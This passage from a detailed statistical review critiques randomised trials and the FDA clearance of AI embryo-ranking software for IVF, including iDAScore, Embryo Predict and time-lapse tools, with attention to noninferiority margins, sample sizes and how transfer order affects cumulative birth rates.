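Some later summaries describe the result too favourably. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* says the AI group "was not inferior either", and ASRM's committee opinion says the trial "showed no harm". Both treat a failure to detect harm as evidence that there was none. The trial can't rule out a loss of 7 pregnancies per 100 transfers, which would be a serious harm.

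### How often the software changed the choice

In the AI group, the researchers could compare the software's choice with the embryologist's for 523 women. Both had picked the same embryo for 344 of them (65.8%). The other 179 (34.2%) were discordant cases, meaning that the two methods picked different embryos. As with Eeva in SelecTIMO, the software could affect the first transfer only in those cases, so

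overall difference = share of discordant cases × difference among discordant cases

Suppose iDAScore raised the pregnancy rate by 5 points. Among 1,000 patients, that would be 50 extra pregnancies, all from the roughly 342 discordant cases. The pregnancy rate in those cases would have to rise by 50/342, or about 15 points. The table shows the same conversion for the trial's other figures, assuming the control group would have had the same share of discordant cases.

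| | All patients | Discordant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in clinical pregnancy | −1.7 points | −5 points |
| Lower end of the interval | −7.7 points | −23 points |
| Upper end of the interval | 4.3 points | 13 points |
| Noninferiority margin | −5 points | −15 points |

A 15-point gain would be large when both embryos already look good. In Kato's study of KIDScore, the gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring embryos was only about 24 points in the youngest and oldest age groups. By the same arithmetic, the 5-point overall margin looks loose, because it would allow software whose picks did almost 15 points worse than the embryologist's when the two disagreed.

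The paper also reports that, within the AI group, the pregnancy rate was 48.3% when the methods agreed and 44.7% when they disagreed. This comparison doesn't test the software, because the two rates come from different patients, all of whom received the embryo iDAScore picked. Agreement may simply be more common when one embryo is outstanding.

A fair test would compare the AI group's discordant cases with the control group's, but nobody ran iDAScore on the control group. If the laboratories kept the videos, Vitrolife could still do it. Leaving out the patients who would have received the same embryo in either group removes a lot of noise, and the overall estimate would then have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way instead of 6. (A future trial could randomise only the discordant cases.)

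### Why the trial was too small

Illingworth and colleagues say they would have needed almost 8,000 patients because the pregnancy rate was unexpectedly high. They had expected 35.4% in the control group, based on the clinics' records of similar patients, but got 48.2%. They give the same explanation in their article for a general audience, *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?*, published by Medical Xpress.

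The high pregnancy rate accounts for very little of this. The important assumption appears in the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020). The planned size assumed that iDAScore would achieve a pregnancy rate 5 points *higher* than the embryologists'. A standard formula for a 90% chance of success is

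patients per group = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (true difference + margin)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pregnancy rates. With 35.4% for embryologists and 40.4% for iDAScore, the bottom line is (0.05 + 0.05)² and the answer is 494 per group, exactly as planned. Here is what happens when the assumptions change:

| Embryologists' pregnancy rate | True effect of iDAScore | Patients needed in total |
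|---|---|---|
| 35.4% | 5 points better (the plan) | 990 |
| 48.2% | 5 points better | 1,050 |
| 48.2% | No difference | 4,200 |
| 35.4% | 1.7 points worse | 8,700 |
| 48.2% | 1.7 points worse | 9,600 |

The higher pregnancy rate alone raises the required sample size by only about 60 patients, and the trial enrolled enough to cover them. Dropping the assumed advantage for iDAScore quadruples the required number. If iDAScore and the embryologists had been equally good, the trial would have had only about a 37% chance of showing noninferiority. With 533 women per group, the pregnancy rate with iDAScore had to be about 1 percentage point higher than with the embryologists to show noninferiority.

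Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a repeat would need about 7,800 participants if iDAScore is truly 1.7 points worse. That figure fits a one-sided 5% test, which is more lenient than the 95% interval they used in the trial. Using the same interval would require the 9,600 participants shown in the table. Both figures depend heavily on the 1.7-point difference, which is very uncertain. If the true shortfall is 5 points or more, no properly run trial of any size should show non-inferiority. Recruiting 7,800 women at this trial's rate would take about 20 years.

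It is unclear why the pregnancy rate was so high. The paper suggests that patients may do better simply because they are in a trial, or that the strict grading scheme improved selection. The grading scheme does not explain the AI group's result well, because it did not determine which embryo those women received, and their rate was also about 11 percentage points above the expected figure.

### Fresh and freeze-all cycles

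The overall result combines two very different ones.

| Type of cycle | iDAScore | Embryologists | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh transfer | 154 of 320 (48.1%) | 157 of 353 (44.5%) | 0.35 |
| Freeze-all | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | 100 of 163 (61.3%) | 0.032 |

A separate test of whether the software's effect differed between the two kinds of cycle gave a P value of 0.022. This result deserves more weight if the researchers planned the test before seeing the data, because surprising patterns are easy to find afterwards. The paper describes the analysis as prespecified in its results section, but calls the finding "an observational post hoc analysis" in its discussion.

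Illingworth and colleagues offer three explanations, but there is some evidence against two of them. One is that women in freeze-all cycles had more blastocysts on day 5 (7.0 on average, compared with 4.2), which gave the software more chances to choose badly. However, the trial found no significant link between the number of blastocysts and the software's effect. The other is that iDAScore may favour embryos that survive freezing and thawing poorly, but it had performed well in earlier studies of thawed embryos, including the one from Rome by Cimadomo and colleagues.

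The last explanation, chance, seems the most likely. The paper reports tests of this kind for at least three factors (age, number of blastocysts and type of cycle). If none of them mattered, the chance of at least one P value as low as 0.022 would still be about 6%. The difference is also implausibly large. If the software changed the choice in a third of freeze-all cycles, its picks in those cycles would have to do about 35 points worse than the embryologists' picks. Even if it changed the choice in half of them, the gap would be 24 points, as large as the one between Kato's worst and best embryos.

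The comparison may also have been flawed. The AI group had more frozen transfers (39.7%, compared with 33.6%), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. If some decisions to freeze everything came after randomisation, the two freeze-all groups may not have been alike. Embryologists also knew which group each woman was in by the time they ranked her frozen embryos, using information up to day 6.

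The fresh transfers alone would have passed the noninferiority test, with an interval from about 4 points behind to 11 ahead. Anyone who relies on that result should also accept the bad result for freeze-all cycles.

A new trial may help to settle this. The university hospital UZ Brussel is recruiting freeze-all patients and randomly assigning them to have their embryos ranked by iDAScore or by an embryologist, according to the TrialX listing *EVALUATION OF A FULLY AUTOMATED AI TOOL FOR EMBRYO RANKING*. Doctors will transfer the embryos one at a time in the ranked order, so the software could affect more than the first transfer. The researchers will count how many transfers each pregnancy takes.

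### A new version before the trial ended

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | An Australian ethics committee approves the trial |
| January 2020 | The first woman enrols, according to the paper |
| February 2020 | The registry lists the trial |
| August 2020 | Vitrolife issues the manual for iDAScore version 1 |
| March 2021 | Planned end of enrolment |
| March 2022 | Vitrolife issues the manual for version 2 |
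| September 2022 | Actual end of enrolment |
| August 2024 | The results appear in *Nature Medicine* |

The registry gives August 2020 as the date of first enrolment, which conflicts with the paper. If the paper is right, enrolment began five weeks before registration. This probably did no harm, because the registered margin and sample size match the published ones.

Enrolment ended a year and a half late. According to *Evaluating iDA on day 5*, a summary from the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, just over 300 women had joined the trial when the application to run it in the UK was written. The UK ethics committee gave its opinion on the application in September 2021, six months after enrolment was due to finish at all sites. The Covid-19 pandemic probably contributed to the delay.

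Pregnancy took up a fairly small part of the four and a half years. Enrolment lasted 32 months, the last women with fresh transfers would have given birth around mid-2023, and analysis and publication took roughly another year. Using an earlier outcome would have saved several months, but faster recruitment could have saved much more.

By the time the trial's results were published, Vitrolife had replaced the software it tested. The *iDAScore User manual* (2022), for version 2, came out six months before the last woman enrolled and more than two years before the results. The researchers correctly used version 1 throughout, since switching partway would have mixed two products in one result. Vitrolife's product page *Fully automated analysis* advertises scoring on days 2 and 3, which only version 2 can do, next to the timing result from the version 1 trial.

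Version 2 may be better at choosing embryos than version 1, since it did slightly better on transferred embryos in Vitrolife's own tests. However, Illingworth and colleagues write in the Medical Xpress article that early tests of version 1 on old records had also suggested it might outperform a human expert, and the trial did not confirm that.

Vitrolife could find out fairly cheaply how far the trial result applies to version 2 by running that version on the trial's videos, if they still exist, and counting how often it picks the same embryo as version 1. If the two agreed for 90% of patients, even a 15-point difference in the other 10% would change the overall pregnancy rate by only 1.5 points. The trial would be much weaker evidence about version 2 if they agreed for only 60%.

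### Are trials too slow for this kind of software?

Illingworth and colleagues conclude that randomised trials may not be the best way to study tools that change this fast. They also point out that no trial of practical size can detect small effects that still matter to patients. Both arguments have some merit. A loss of 1.7 percentage points would mean 17 fewer pregnancies per 1,000 first transfers, and their trial could not distinguish that from no loss at all.

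As an alternative, the paper cites work on using large databases to imitate a trial. Researchers specify the trial they would like to run, find past patients who received each treatment, and adjust for the differences between them. Records from clinics that did not use the software have selective labels in the cases where the doctor and the software would have chosen different embryos, because the doctor transferred the software's preferred embryo later, usually after a failure, or never. Records from clinics that do use the software avoid this problem but can be confounded by clinic and date, as in the UK before-and-after study.

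Progress Educational Trust's *How fast is too fast?*, a commentary on the SelecTIMO trial of Eeva, instead blames companies for selling tools before anyone has tested them properly. Other people then have to run the trials, and the findings are "old news" because the products have changed by the time they come out. On this view, companies should test before selling. The commentary appeared before the iDAScore results, but its argument applies to them too. iDAScore is a milder example because Vitrolife funded its own trial, but the company issued the version 1 manual four years before the results came out.

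Testing first means patients would wait years for a tool that might help them. For iDAScore, the harm from waiting seems small, since the only benefit the trial demonstrated was saving about three minutes of an embryologist's time per patient. ASRM also wants evidence before clinics adopt these tools, and calls for well-designed randomised trials "or alternative methods". That wording allows quicker studies, but the committee does not specify which would be good enough.

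## The LOTUS trial and the FDA clearance of Embryo Predict

Alife's Embryo Predict was also tested in a randomised trial, LOTUS, which showed noninferiority, unlike the iDAScore trial. The clinical pregnancy rate was 72.9% when embryologists used the software and 68.0% when they used morphology grading alone. The noninferiority margin was 10 percentage points, twice the margin in the iDAScore trial. If the two trials had swapped margins, LOTUS would have failed to show noninferiority and the iDAScore trial would have shown it.

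### How the trial worked

Alife ran LOTUS at seven US clinics from 2022 to 2024. *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* (trials.co, 2022) is a copy of the trial's early registration, which used the software's former name. It limited the trial to women aged 22 to 42 who had at least eight eggs collected and planned to have a single embryo transferred. It excluded women using donor eggs.

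Alife randomly assigned the women to two equal groups, balanced by age, clinic and genetic testing. In both groups, an embryologist first graded the blastocysts in the clinic's usual way. In the control group, the embryologist chose which embryo to transfer using these grades alone. In the AI group, the embryologist then looked at the Embryo Predict scores and normally chose the embryo with the highest score, but could overrule the software. LOTUS compared embryologists with and without the software, whereas the iDAScore trial tested the software's choices alone. LOTUS was also open label, meaning that patients and staff knew who was in which group.

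The FDA published these results in its clearance summary (the differences for the subgroups are calculated from its counts):

| Clinical pregnancy | With Embryo Predict | Grading alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women analysed | 97 of 133 (72.9%) | 102 of 150 (68.0%) | 4.9 (95% CI −5.7 to 15.6) |
| Under 35 | 59 of 77 (76.6%) | 59 of 86 (68.6%) | 8.0 |
| 35–37 | 17 of 27 (63.0%) | 26 of 36 (72.2%) | −9.3 |
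| Over 37 | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 11.7 |
| Day-5 blastocysts | 77 of 102 (75.5%) | 75 of 110 (68.2%) | 7.3 |
| Day-6 or day-7 blastocysts | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | −3.0 |

The overall result is compatible with anything from 57 fewer pregnancies per 1,000 women with the software to 156 more. The subgroup results are mostly noise. There is no obvious reason why the software would help women under 35 and over 37 but harm those in between.

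The trial also recorded no adverse events related to the device. This is weak evidence of safety, because ranking software can harm a patient mainly by putting the wrong embryo first. The clinic would record that as a failed transfer, and nobody would know the software had caused it.

### The 161 women missing from the main result

Alife enrolled 444 women, but the main analysis covers only 283. To be included, a woman had to have a transfer and at least two blastocysts to choose from. If she had genetic test results, at least two blastocysts had to be euploid. The FDA does not report how many women were excluded for each reason or from each group.

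The trial's "intention-to-treat" population left out women who had no transfer, so it was not truly intention-to-treat. The FDA gives pregnancy rates only for the 283.

Excluding women who had only one usable embryo makes sense because no ranking can change which embryo they receive. Including them makes the two groups look more alike and a noninferiority test easier to pass. The exclusion is fair as long as the software doesn't influence who has two usable embryos.

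In an open-label trial, group assignment might influence which patients stay in the analysis. Suppose a patient in the AI group has one good blastocyst and one borderline one, and the software gives the borderline one a very low score. The embryologist decides not to biopsy or freeze it, so the patient has one embryo left and is excluded from the analysis. In the control group, the embryologist keeps the borderline blastocyst and the patient stays in. If patients like this have below-average chances of pregnancy, the AI group's pregnancy rate rises without the software having helped anyone.

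Nothing in the published results shows that this happened. Embryologists were supposed to judge which embryos were suitable before they saw the scores, so it should be uncommon. The women analysed in the two groups were also similar in age, body mass index and race.

The group sizes are a small warning sign, though. If Alife randomised all 444 women, each group should have started with about 222. That would mean 89 women are missing from the AI group and 72 from the control group, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. The missing women could also change the result:

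- If none of them became pregnant, the rates for everyone randomised would be 43.7% with the software (97 of 222) and 45.9% without it (102 of 222). The confidence interval would extend to 11.5 points behind, and the trial would fail even with its 10-point margin.
- If 29% of the missing women in each group became pregnant, the two groups would be level.
- If 50% did, the AI group would be 1.6 points ahead.

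The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because women with a single good embryo often become pregnant, but women who never had a transfer could not become pregnant from the treatment. Alife could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many women were randomised to each group, what happened to them and why some were left out of the analysis.

### When embryologists overruled the software

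For 25 of the 133 women in the AI group, the clinic did not transfer the embryo with the highest score. In 13 of these cases, the chosen embryo scored at least 0.1 below the top one, and 77% of those women became pregnant. In the other 12, the gap was less than 0.1, and 75% became pregnant. The FDA summary concludes that overriding the software had no apparent adverse effect on pregnancy.

The overrides show that embryologists were willing to disagree with the software, at least in a trial. LOTUS rightly kept the women affected in the AI group, because overrides are part of how clinics would use the software.

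But these 13 cases can't show whether the embryologists were right to overrule the software, because nobody knows what would have happened with the top-scoring embryos. If those embryos had a 90% chance of implanting, overruling the software was a mistake even though most of the women became pregnant. Embryologists may also overrule the software more often when a patient has several excellent embryos, and such patients are likely to become pregnant whichever one is chosen. Thirteen women are also far too few to estimate the pregnancy rate precisely, since the ten pregnancies are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 92%.

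The more useful number is how often the software changed the embryologist's choice. Alife registered disagreement between the two as a secondary outcome, but the FDA summary reports only the cases where the embryologist overrode the software. It omits cases where the embryologist first preferred a different embryo and then followed the software.

In the iDAScore trial, the software and the embryologist disagreed for 34% of women. Applying that rate to LOTUS gives a rough estimate of 45 disagreements. If the 25 overrides were among them, the software changed the choice for only about 20 women. Its 4.9-point lead amounts to six or seven extra pregnancies, so its picks for those 20 women would have needed a pregnancy rate about 33 points higher than the embryologists' picks. That would match the widest gap between low-scoring and high-scoring embryos in Kato's study. Even if the software and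 the embryologists disagreed for half of the women in LOTUS, the software's picks would have needed an advantage of about 16 points. Much of the lead is therefore probably due to chance.

### What Alife has published

The FDA summary is the most detailed account of the trial so far. No peer-reviewed report of the full trial seems to have appeared, and neither have any live-birth results. *Evaluation of the Effect on Ongoing Pregnancy Rate of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Barash, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is a conference abstract that presents an interim analysis. The clinic group Ovation Fertility listed a talk on the randomised trial at ASRM's meeting in October 2025.

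A full paper should also explain why the trial grew. In July 2022, Alife planned to enrol 230 women and finish collecting pregnancy results in March 2023. A later copy of the registration, Biotech Hunter's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool*, gives an enrolment of 440 and a completion date of October 2024. Enlarging a trial is harmless unless somebody has already compared the groups' results, in which case the researchers could extend a disappointing trial and stop a promising one, making a false success more likely. The interim analysis was such a comparison, but it may have come before or after the decision to enlarge the trial. A standard correction for one interim analysis would not overturn the result at the 10-point margin, because its P value was 0.003.

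The LOTUS registration lists no outcome later than the 8-week scan. Live births would be fairly easy to add, since the last pregnancies should have ended by about mid-2025 and US clinics already report births for the national statistics. Births are worth checking because the difference between the groups in the iDAScore trial was larger at birth than at the heartbeat stage.

### The same margin for both trials

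The table applies both margins to both trials, with the iDAScore figures from *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*.

| Trial | Difference in points (95% CI) | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) | Fails | Passes (margin used) |
| iDAScore | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | Fails (margin used) | Passes |

LOTUS narrowly fails with a 5-point margin. It would pass a more lenient one-sided 5% test, and the iDAScore trial would not. LOTUS therefore has the better result, but the two results differ much less than "passed" and "failed" suggest.

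The wide margin mostly made up for the trial's small size. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so doubling the margin cuts it to about a quarter, and LOTUS analysed about a quarter as many women as the iDAScore trial. Each trial could therefore pass by its own rule only if the AI group came out slightly ahead, by about 1 percentage point for iDAScore and a little less for LOTUS. If Embryo Predict made no difference, LOTUS had about a 44% chance of passing.

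### How to justify a margin

In drug trials, researchers usually justify a margin in two steps. They first estimate how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo. The margin has to be smaller than that, or a useless drug could pass. They then decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up in return for the new drug's other advantages, such as fewer side effects.

For embryo ranking, the equivalent of a placebo is picking at random from the usable embryos. Suppose a patient has four good blastocysts. The embryologist's favourite has a 68% chance of producing a pregnancy, and the other three have 58% each. Random picking would choose the favourite a quarter of the time, so its pregnancy rate would be 60.5%. That is 7.5 points below the embryologist's rate but within LOTUS's margin, so a large enough trial would show random picking to be noninferior.

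No trial seems to have measured how much better embryologists are than random selection at choosing embryos. In ROVER, Alife's study with simulated patients, they may have been no better. Without a trial measurement, a margin of 10 points, or even 5, is hard to defend.

The second step is also difficult for Embryo Predict, because patients got nothing in return for the loss that the margin allowed. Software that replaces manual grading at least saves time, but in LOTUS, embryologists did all their usual grading and then also looked at the score. When a tool only adds work, patients need to know whether it improves their chances, which requires a superiority trial. Detecting an improvement from 68% to 73% would take about 2,600 women with at least two embryos each.

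A 10-point drop in the pregnancy rate would be serious. Among 1,000 women like those in the control group, about 680 would become pregnant after the first transfer with grading alone, compared with about 580 with software that was 10 points worse. The additional 100 women whose first transfer failed would have to wait, and often pay, for another one. Many could still become pregnant from a later transfer, but those who stopped after one failure, because of money or distress, would lose that chance.

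As with iDAScore, the margin looks even looser in discordant cases, where the software and the embryologist choose different embryos. If these make up 34% of cases, an overall loss of 10 points means a loss of 29 points among them. The software could choose one of the worst-looking embryos over one of the best in nearly all of them and still come close to passing.

In Alife's defence, pregnancy rates were much higher in LOTUS than in the iDAScore trial. The 10-point margin in LOTUS was about 15% of the control group's 68% pregnancy rate, while the iDAScore trial's 5-point margin was 14% of its expected control rate of 35.4%. If the acceptable loss is a fixed share of pregnancies, the two margins are nearly the same. However, a patient has no obvious reason to accept a larger absolute loss because her chances are good.

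It is also unclear when Alife chose the margin. The July 2022 registration gives no margin and does not describe LOTUS as a noninferiority trial, so outsiders can't tell from it whether anyone chose the margin after seeing the data. ANZCTR published the iDAScore trial's margin in advance, which rules this out for that trial.

### Do the two trials disagree?

Chang describes the two trials as divergent and suggests this is because one system analyses video and the other still images, and because the control groups and patients differed. The review concludes that AI embryo selection is "platform-dependent", meaning that some products work and others don't.

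The two results are statistically compatible, so that explanation isn't necessary. The estimates differ by 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from −5.6 to 18.8. If both products had exactly the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Averaging the trials, with more weight on the larger one, gives a difference of −0.1 points (−5.3 to 5.1). This average is only a rough guide, since the products and patients differ, but it doesn't suggest that either product beats an embryologist.

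The contrast comes from comparing verdicts ("met" and "failed") instead of effects. Two trials of the same product could easily reach opposite verdicts by chance or because they used different margins.

Even a real difference between the two trials' results would not show that the software caused it. LOTUS let embryologists overrule the software and included women who had genetic tests, while the iDAScore trial did neither. If Embryo Predict did better, the embryologists' corrections might be the reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test both products on the same kind of patients under the same rules.

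Chang's advice that clinics should not assume one product's results apply to another is still sensible. The products may well differ, but these trials are too imprecise to show whether they do. The review rates LOTUS at high risk of bias because it had not been peer reviewed, and cites only Alife's web page for its results. It also expands the trial's name as "Live birth Outcomes from Time-lapse Using AI", although LOTUS measured heartbeats and the software scores still images.

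### What the FDA certified

The FDA cleared Embryo Predict on 15 May 2026 through the 510(k) process, as substantially equivalent to an older device, Eeva. To be cleared this way, a new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If its technology is different, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one.

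Eeva and Embryo Predict do quite different jobs:

| | Eeva | Embryo Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Time-lapse video of the first days | One still image, plus patient age, donor-egg status and day of culture |
| Used to choose | Embryos for transfer on day 3 | Blastocysts on days 5 to 7 |
| Output | High or low chance of becoming a blastocyst | Score from 0 to 1 |

The FDA accepted that Eeva and Embryo Predict have the same intended use, to give embryologists extra information when they choose an embryo for transfer. But Eeva tries to predict whether an embryo will become a blastocyst, and every embryo that Embryo Predict scores already is one. Evidence that Eeva works is therefore no evidence that Embryo Predict can choose between blastocysts.

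"As effective as Eeva" is also a low standard for a product meant to help patients get pregnant. In the SelecTIMO trial, Eeva made no detectable difference to pregnancies or births, so a product could match it without helping anyone have a baby.

The clearance has some value because the FDA reviewed Alife's software and cybersecurity testing and accepted its evidence that the software works as intended as an aid to embryologists. Alife also ran a randomised trial, which the rules for this device class did not require. It is reasonable to allow the sale of an optional aid if embryologists keep control and clinics don't discard embryos because of a low score.

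But the last page of the FDA's summary states that the evidence "does not support improved clinical pregnancy outcomes when using the subject device" compared with standard care. It also warns that results may differ in community clinics because Alife did not test the software with embryologists of varying experience. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of ROVER, whose five embryologists had "varying experience levels". The clearance letter refers Alife to a regulation that forbids companies from presenting this kind of clearance as official approval.

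Alife Health (2026) announced the clearance two weeks later and put Embryo Predict on sale in the United States. The product already had the CE mark it needs in the European Union. Provided that the missing women did not distort the result, clinics now have reasonable evidence that using it with an embryologist's judgement won't lower the first-transfer pregnancy rate by more than about 6 percentage points, but they don't yet have good evidence that it raises the rate.

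## Time-lapse trials: what changing the order of transfer can achieve

The iDAScore and LOTUS trials tested only whether choosing embryos with software keeps the pregnancy rate after the first transfer acceptably close to the rate embryologists achieve without it. Other trials have tested whether older time-lapse tools, which rank embryos by the timing of their cell divisions, raise pregnancy or birth rates, and the large recent ones found no clear gain. Those results matter for newer AI because both kinds of tool help patients by changing the order in which a doctor transfers their embryos. If a patient eventually has every embryo transferred, the order affects how soon she has a baby but not whether she has one.

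### A trial with live birth as its main outcome

Bhide, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness and safety of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation*, reported the TILT trial. Between 2018 and 2022 they randomly assigned 1,575 participants at seven clinics in the UK and Hong Kong to three equal groups. Everyone had at least three normally fertilised eggs, and nobody was using donor eggs or sperm or planning genetic tests. The embryologists knew which group each patient was in, but the patients and their doctors did not.

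| Group | Incubation | How embryologists chose | Live births after the first transfer | Difference from standard care in points (97.5% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lapse imaging | Undisturbed | Appearance and timings | 175 of 520 (33.7%) | 0.7 (−5.9 to 7.3) |
| Undisturbed culture | Undisturbed | Appearance | 189 of 516 (36.6%) | 3.6 (−3.0 to 10.2) |
| Standard care | Removed for checks | Appearance | 172 of 522 (33.0%) | |

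(The intervals are 97.5% instead of the usual 95% because the team made two main comparisons and split the allowance for chance findings between them.)

To isolate the effect of ranking, you have to compare the two groups with undisturbed incubation, which differed only in whether embryologists used the timings. The table does not include this comparison. The birth rate was 3.0 percentage points lower with the timings, and a simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 8.8 points lower to 2.8 points higher. Bhide and colleagues planned to test this difference only if one of the main comparisons showed a benefit, so they did not report it.

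The trial was well run. A charity and Hong Kong research funds paid for most of it, only 17 participants had no recorded outcome, and women who never reached a transfer stayed in the analysis, unlike in LOTUS. But it was an imperfect test of ranking. Some women with three fertilised eggs would have ended up with only one usable embryo, and about a fifth of participants had two embryos transferred at once, which makes the order less important. Each clinic also used its own time-lapse system, so the result applies to time-lapse as clinics used it, not to any particular algorithm.

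The trial, TILT, is less definitive than Bhide and colleagues say. They designed it to detect a rise in the birth rate from 26.5% to 35.25%, a very large effect for a change in the order of transfer, and the result still allows a gain of up to 7 percentage points from the whole time-lapse package. They also write that they know of no substantial new time-lapse technology that has overtaken the systems they tested, although Vitrolife had issued its first iDAScore manual in 2020. TILT doesn't show whether applying deep learning to the same videos works better than using timings.

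### KIDScore and the pooled evidence

In *A double-blind randomized controlled trial investigating a time-lapse algorithm for selecting*, Ahlström, Lundin and colleagues (2022) tested ranking on its own, using KIDScore D5, Vitrolife's tool for scoring embryos from timings and grades. At all 10 Nordic clinics in the trial, the embryos grew in the same kind of time-lapse incubator. Each patient had at least two good blastocysts. As in the later iDAScore trial, an embryologist recorded a first choice before the computer assigned the patient to a group.

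At 6 to 8 weeks, 175 of 369 patients in the KIDScore group (47.4%) had a pregnancy with a heartbeat, compared with 181 of 376 (48.1%) in the control group. The difference was −0.7 percentage points (95% CI −8.2 to 6.7).

KIDScore changed the embryologist's choice for 42% of patients, more often than iDAScore did. The researchers had planned to detect a gain of 7 points, which would have required KIDScore's picks to do about 17 points better in those patients. They had planned to enrol 1,656 patients but stopped at 776, mainly because Covid restrictions had slowed recruitment. Vitrolife updated the software during the trial, so the result combines three versions. Pregnancy rates with the two main versions were almost the same (46.8% and 47.8%).

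SelecTIMO, the Dutch trial of Eeva, also isolated ranking. Together the three trials give a better estimate than any one of them:

| Trial | Ranking method added | Outcome after the first transfer | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelecTIMO | Eeva | Ongoing pregnancy | 0.3 (−5.7 to 6.3) |
| KIDScore trial | KIDScore D5 | Heartbeat at 6–8 weeks | −0.7 (−8.2 to 6.7) |
| TILT | Timings, by each clinic's own method | Live birth | −3.0 (−8.8 to 2.8) |

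Averaging the results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives −1.2 points (−4.9 to 2.4). This average is rough because the tools and outcomes differ, but it makes a gain of 5 points or more from time-lapse ranking look unlikely. Neither SelecTIMO nor the KIDScore trial rules out such a gain on its own.

The standard pooled review, Cochrane's *Time-lapse systems for embryo incubation and embryo assessment*, is older than all three. It covers nine trials with 2,955 couples, found by a search in January 2019. Only two of those trials, with 463 couples, kept all embryos in time-lapse incubators and compared clinical pregnancy with and without selection software. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.67 to 1.42), where 1 means no difference.

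Three trials compared the combination of software and incubator with conventional care. The odds ratio for live birth was 1.12 (0.92 to 1.36), but the results varied far more between trials than chance would explain. Cochrane rated the evidence as low or very low quality and found no data on cumulative live birth. Rubio and colleagues reported a significant benefit in a large trial in 2014, but as Ahlström and colleagues point out, its design could not separate the effect of better ranking from that of better incubation.

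By 2024, researchers had published six more randomised trials, according to the review *Developmental perturbation in human embryos*. In *Time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation and assessment to improve reproductive outcomes*, Park, Lambalk and colleagues set out a plan to combine individual participants' records from the time-lapse trials. The combined records could show whether any group of patients benefits, but no results seem to have been published.

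### Smaller and unfinished AI trials

Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* mentions a small randomised trial from 2025 in which AI was "just as good as, if not better than" traditional selection. The article doesn't name the trial or give any figures, so readers can't check the claim. The trial may be LOTUS, which was on a conference programme that year. A small trial can't establish that two methods are equally good. With 100 patients per group and pregnancy rates near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about 14 percentage points either way.

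Vitrolife funded a pilot trial, KiDA, to compare iDAScore with KIDScore. Vitrolife's registry entry, *Comparing KIDScore D5 and iDAScore*, lists an enrolment of 165 and gives the purpose as collecting pregnancy rates to help plan a larger trial. Results for 126 randomised patients show the same clinical pregnancy rate with both tools. That is a reasonable number of patients for planning but far too few to show which tool is better.

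Another trial, registered in 2026, will test a system called NICS-AI on 520 participants. The system analyses DNA that the embryo has shed into its culture fluid and combines the result with the embryo's appearance and speed of development (*Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer*, 2026).

The most informative trial under way is probably UZ Brussel's trial of iDAScore in freeze-all patients, because it counts how many transfers each pregnancy takes. Better ranking should reduce that number even if no more patients eventually have a baby. The trial's 2025 listing on DecenTrialz, a clinical-trials website, gives a target of 1,325 participants and a duration of 198 weeks, so results are unlikely before late 2029.

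### Why the order doesn't change the total

Suppose a patient has three embryos, with a 50%, a 40% and a 30% chance of leading to a live birth. The doctor transfers one at a time and stops after a birth. The patient ends up without a baby only if all three embryos fail, and the chance of that is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The cumulative chance of a live birth is therefore 79%. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the best and worst possible rankings lead to the same number of patients with a baby.

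The number of transfers does depend on the order. Every patient has a first transfer, those whose first transfer fails have a second, and those who fail twice have a third. The expected numbers are:

- Best order: 1 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.80 transfers
- Worst order: 1 + 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.6) = 2.12 transfers

| | After one transfer | After two | After three | Expected transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
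| Best order (50, 40, 30) | 50% | 70% | 79% | 1.80 |
| Random order (average) | 40% | 64% | 79% | 1.96 |
| Worst order (30, 40, 50) | 30% | 58% | 79% | 2.12 |

A trial that measures only the first transfer compares figures in the first column, where ranking makes the largest difference. That is a sensible place to look for a benefit, but a gain there is not a gain in the number of families who eventually have a child. If a clinic used the first column to advertise "10 points more births", most of those extra births would have happened anyway, a few months later.

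Cornelisse and colleagues' Dutch trial of day-5 against day-3 transfer came close to this pattern, with fewer transfers per birth but almost no change in how many women had a baby within a year. In SelecTIMO, the number of transfers didn't change either. *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection* (Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.92 transfers per woman with Eeva and 1.94 in each of the other groups.

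### When the order does change the total

The calculation assumes that patients continue treatment until they have a baby or run out of embryos. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* makes the same assumption when it argues that re-ordering "cannot in principle change cumulative live birth". But some patients stop early because of money, distress, illness or separation.

Suppose 30% of the patients in the example give up after each failed transfer. The cumulative chance is then

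- 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 68% in the best order
- 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 60% in the worst order

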